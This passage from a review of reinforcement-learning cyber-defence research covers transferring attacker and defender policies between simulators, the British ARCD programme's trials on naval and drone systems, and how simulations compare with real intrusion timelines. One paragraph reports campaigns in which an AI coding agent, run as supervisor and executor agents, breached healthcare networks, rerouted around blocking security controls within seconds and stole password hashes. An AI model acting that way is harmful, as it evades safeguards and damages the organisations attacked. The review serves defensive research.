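Training on real machines is slow, so most groups train in a simulator and then transfer the policy. Hicks and colleagues divide the difficulty of transfer into two gaps. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from how the researchers represent the problem to the agent as observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a network would leave the modelling gap. For example, a defender trained with an input showing whether each machine is compromised would get only logs and alerts on a real network.

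Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, studied transfer with attackers instead of defenders. They needed two translations to run a policy π from simulator A in simulator B. One, φ, turns B's state into the form that the policy expects, and the other, ψ, turns the chosen action into one that B can carry out:

action in B = ψ(π(φ(state in B)))

They wrote both translations by hand, describing each machine by how far the attack on it had got. They then added a neural network, called an encoder, that makes data from the two simulators look alike. The attacker trained with PPO in Cyberwheel and moved to another simulator, NetSecGame, without retraining:

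| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not given | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation by hand | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation by hand and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The hand-written translation produced nearly all of the benefit, but the attacker's success still fell by more than half when it moved to the other simulator. Saika and colleagues credit the encoder with shrinking the gap between the two simulators by 70%, but it did so by lowering the attacker's success in the simulator where it was trained, without raising it in the other. The encoder was essential when the simulators differed more. In Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator, the attacker won all 20 test episodes with the encoder and none without it.

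The evidence from an emulated network is thinner. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred attacker and an attacker native to that environment used each type of action. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions. It was about 0.086 after the transfer and 0.111 for the original policy. A similar mix of actions doesn't show that the actions worked, since an attacker could run the right exploits on the wrong machines. Saika and colleagues leave full emulation to future work, and list delayed feedback and exploits that don't match the installed software among the obstacles.

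### Ships, drones and a virtual military network

The largest effort to take learned defenders beyond simulators was Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British programme funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the programme's research on defence concepts, reports in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) that ARCD awarded more than 100 contracts and spent over £20 million on research before it ended in March 2025.

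An early system, CAESAR, pairs a simulator with an emulator. In a 2024 poster, Miles reported that the company Trustworthy AI had for the first time moved attacking and defending agents from the simulator to the emulator. In the emulator, the defender acts through Elastic's commercial security software and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional penetration testers use. Training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system. The poster does not include success rates for the transferred agents.

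The project most relevant to multi-agent learning concerned the system that controls a warship's machinery. The engineering company BMT, with Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP), trained a team of defenders with MAPPO in an abstract simulator. Frazer-Nash reports that the defenders took on separate roles without instruction, such as containing an infection and removing it, and that teams did better than a single agent. The CybORG studies of teamwork lack this comparison. However, the newsletter gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the single agent had the same information. The single agent may also have done worse only because it was harder to train.

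BMT then installed trained defenders on Dstl's proxy for a Royal Navy platform management system. To connect the defenders to the equipment, Dstl wrote a layer of software that does much the same job as the translations φ and ψ. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the result a world first for a representative military control system. The installation shows that a policy trained in simulation can operate equipment of this kind. Neither account reports how many attacks the defenders stopped there, so we can't tell from them how well the defenders protect the equipment.

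Other ARCD teams worked only in simulation. Cambridge Consultants trained cooperating defenders to protect a convoy from attacks on navigation and on communication between vehicles. The Smith Institute trained defenders that share their beliefs about the state of the network and can learn to distrust reports from compromised parts of it. In early results, a group trained on a 9-machine network won 88.4% of its games on a 50-machine network.

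The programme's other physical trials used a single agent. The security company Exalens built a "first aid" agent that contains an attack until specialists can repair the damage. It first defended a small robot against a real attack. Initial field trials on a military drone then showed that it could issue responses.

ADSP's demonstration agent had the most independent test. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, from April 2025, describes how the defence company used the PrimAITE simulator to compare agents that others had trained, then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. QinetiQ measured whether the network's users could complete their missions, with and without an attack. This separates the harm done by the attacker from the harm done by the defender, whereas a CAGE Challenge 4 score adds the two together. The evaluation found differences in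 how the two environments were set up and suggested that more varied training would make the agent more robust. QinetiQ's account includes no scores. Hicks and colleagues cite a report by James Short that the transfer had "some success" but took a lot of engineering.

A test against human attackers would be more demanding. Frazer-Nash announced a five-day exercise in which professional attackers from Accenture would compete against Trustworthy AI's defender. It was to be the programme's first test of this kind, but the closing article in May 2025 doesn't give the outcome.

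| Work | Where the policy ran | Learning agents | Success rate reported there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benabderrahmane and Rawhan | Fixed logs | Several classifiers that vote | Detection only |
| Phan and colleagues | Seven virtual machines | One defender | 84.7% of attacks mitigated |
| Saika and colleagues | Other simulators and, in part, an emulator | One attacker | Only in the simulators |
| Miles, CAESAR | Emulated network | Attackers and defenders | None |
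| Frazer-Nash, ship system | Proxy for naval equipment | A team of defenders | None |
| Frazer-Nash, first aid | Robot and drone | One defender | None |
| QinetiQ, demonstration agent | Virtual military network | One defender | None |

### How real intrusions compare

Incident responders measure *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It reports an average of 122 days for cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true dwell times for the stealthiest groups are probably longer.

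At the rough conversion of 12 minutes per step used earlier for CAGE Challenge 4, 14 days is 1,680 steps and 122 days is 14,640, while an episode has 500. Lengthening the episodes would not be enough to train a defender to prevent damage that far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage 1,680 steps away counts for less than a ten-millionth of its full value. DeepStage's episodes are shorter still, at four to eight hours.

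Mandiant attributes much of the increase in dwell time to attackers who settle in edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN servers, that usually lack standard monitoring. Espionage groups also hide by using functions the network already provides. The Polish intruders did both, entering through the firewall and spreading by remote desktop. In CAGE Challenge 4, by contrast, every machine in a defended zone can raise an alarm, and the attacker uses eight actions, which don't include logging in with a stolen password. Exploits were the most common way in among Mandiant's cases, but accounted for only 32%.

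Some attackers now also react far faster than a simulator's time step. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, describes four attack campaigns that the security company CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026, all of which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. One attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations using a supervisor agent that chose the next task and an executor agent that carried it out. When security controls blocked their first attempt inside one network, the agents switched to another route to the domain controller in 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later they had copied five password hashes, the scrambled form in which a server stores passwords.

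DeepStage would have made three or four decisions in that time. On Phan and colleagues' own scale of responsiveness, it reaches 0.90 out of 1 after about 20 minutes. In CAGE Challenge 4, the block, the change of plan and the theft could all fall within two steps. The scripted attacker there acts on fixed probabilities and cannot change its plan. Trident's attackers can change strategy, but only between episodes.

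| | CAGE Challenge 4 | DeepStage | Field records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an attack | 500 steps, roughly four days | 4 to 8 hours | Median of 14 days before discovery |
| Attacker's methods | Eight actions | Variants of ten playbooks | Open-ended, including valid logins and built-in functions |
| Reaction to a block | Another draw from a fixed table | No learning from the defence | A new route after 29 seconds in one AI-run case |
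| Monitoring | Every defended machine | Every defended machine | Often missing on edge devices |

A defender for real networks would have to handle both extremes. At one step every 29 seconds, a 122-day campaign would take over 360,000 steps. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators in which actions have realistic durations and can overlap. They point to R3ACE, which advances from event to event instead of in fixed steps, but its developers have shown it only on a very small problem.

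AI-run intrusions are not yet typical. CrowdStrike could study these four because the attackers had left their tools in open directories, so its evidence may exclude more careful groups. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* (October 2026) finds that attackers exploit serious new flaws within three days on average but have been slow to adopt AI agents. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) likewise reports no "sea change for practical defense" from AI. But security teams' workload is growing, and Palo Alto Networks researchers warn that the teams will need structural changes to handle it, according to Jones (2026) in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*.

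### Whether anyone uses learned response policies

Rice and colleagues knew of no such policy in production in November 2026, and no announcement since appears to have changed this. There may be undisclosed exceptions in military systems, but the public record of the British programme suggests otherwise. The near-term uses that Frazer-Nash identified in 2025 were simulated users and attackers for a military training range, and tools that help analysts understand a network. The response policies had only reached the demonstration stage. The telecoms company BT described trials on business networks as part of a long-term plan.

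Governments have kept funding the research. Dudman and Bull describe a 2024 agreement between British, American and Canadian defence research bodies to collaborate on AI and cybersecurity, and say the research behind it aims for fully autonomous defence. Bates and colleagues, whose work has British government funding, were still using abstract simulations in February 2026 and said thorough evaluation was needed before deployment.

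QinetiQ says that before armed forces can use an autonomous defender in operations, they need agreed standards for accepting it, ways for it to work with human operators, and software that connects it to existing systems. ARCD had started on the second of these with a prototype console that let military users give a defender more or less freedom to act and step in when they disagreed with it. It had also begun to test off-the-shelf language models as an alternative to reinforcement learning, because they need no special training for each network.
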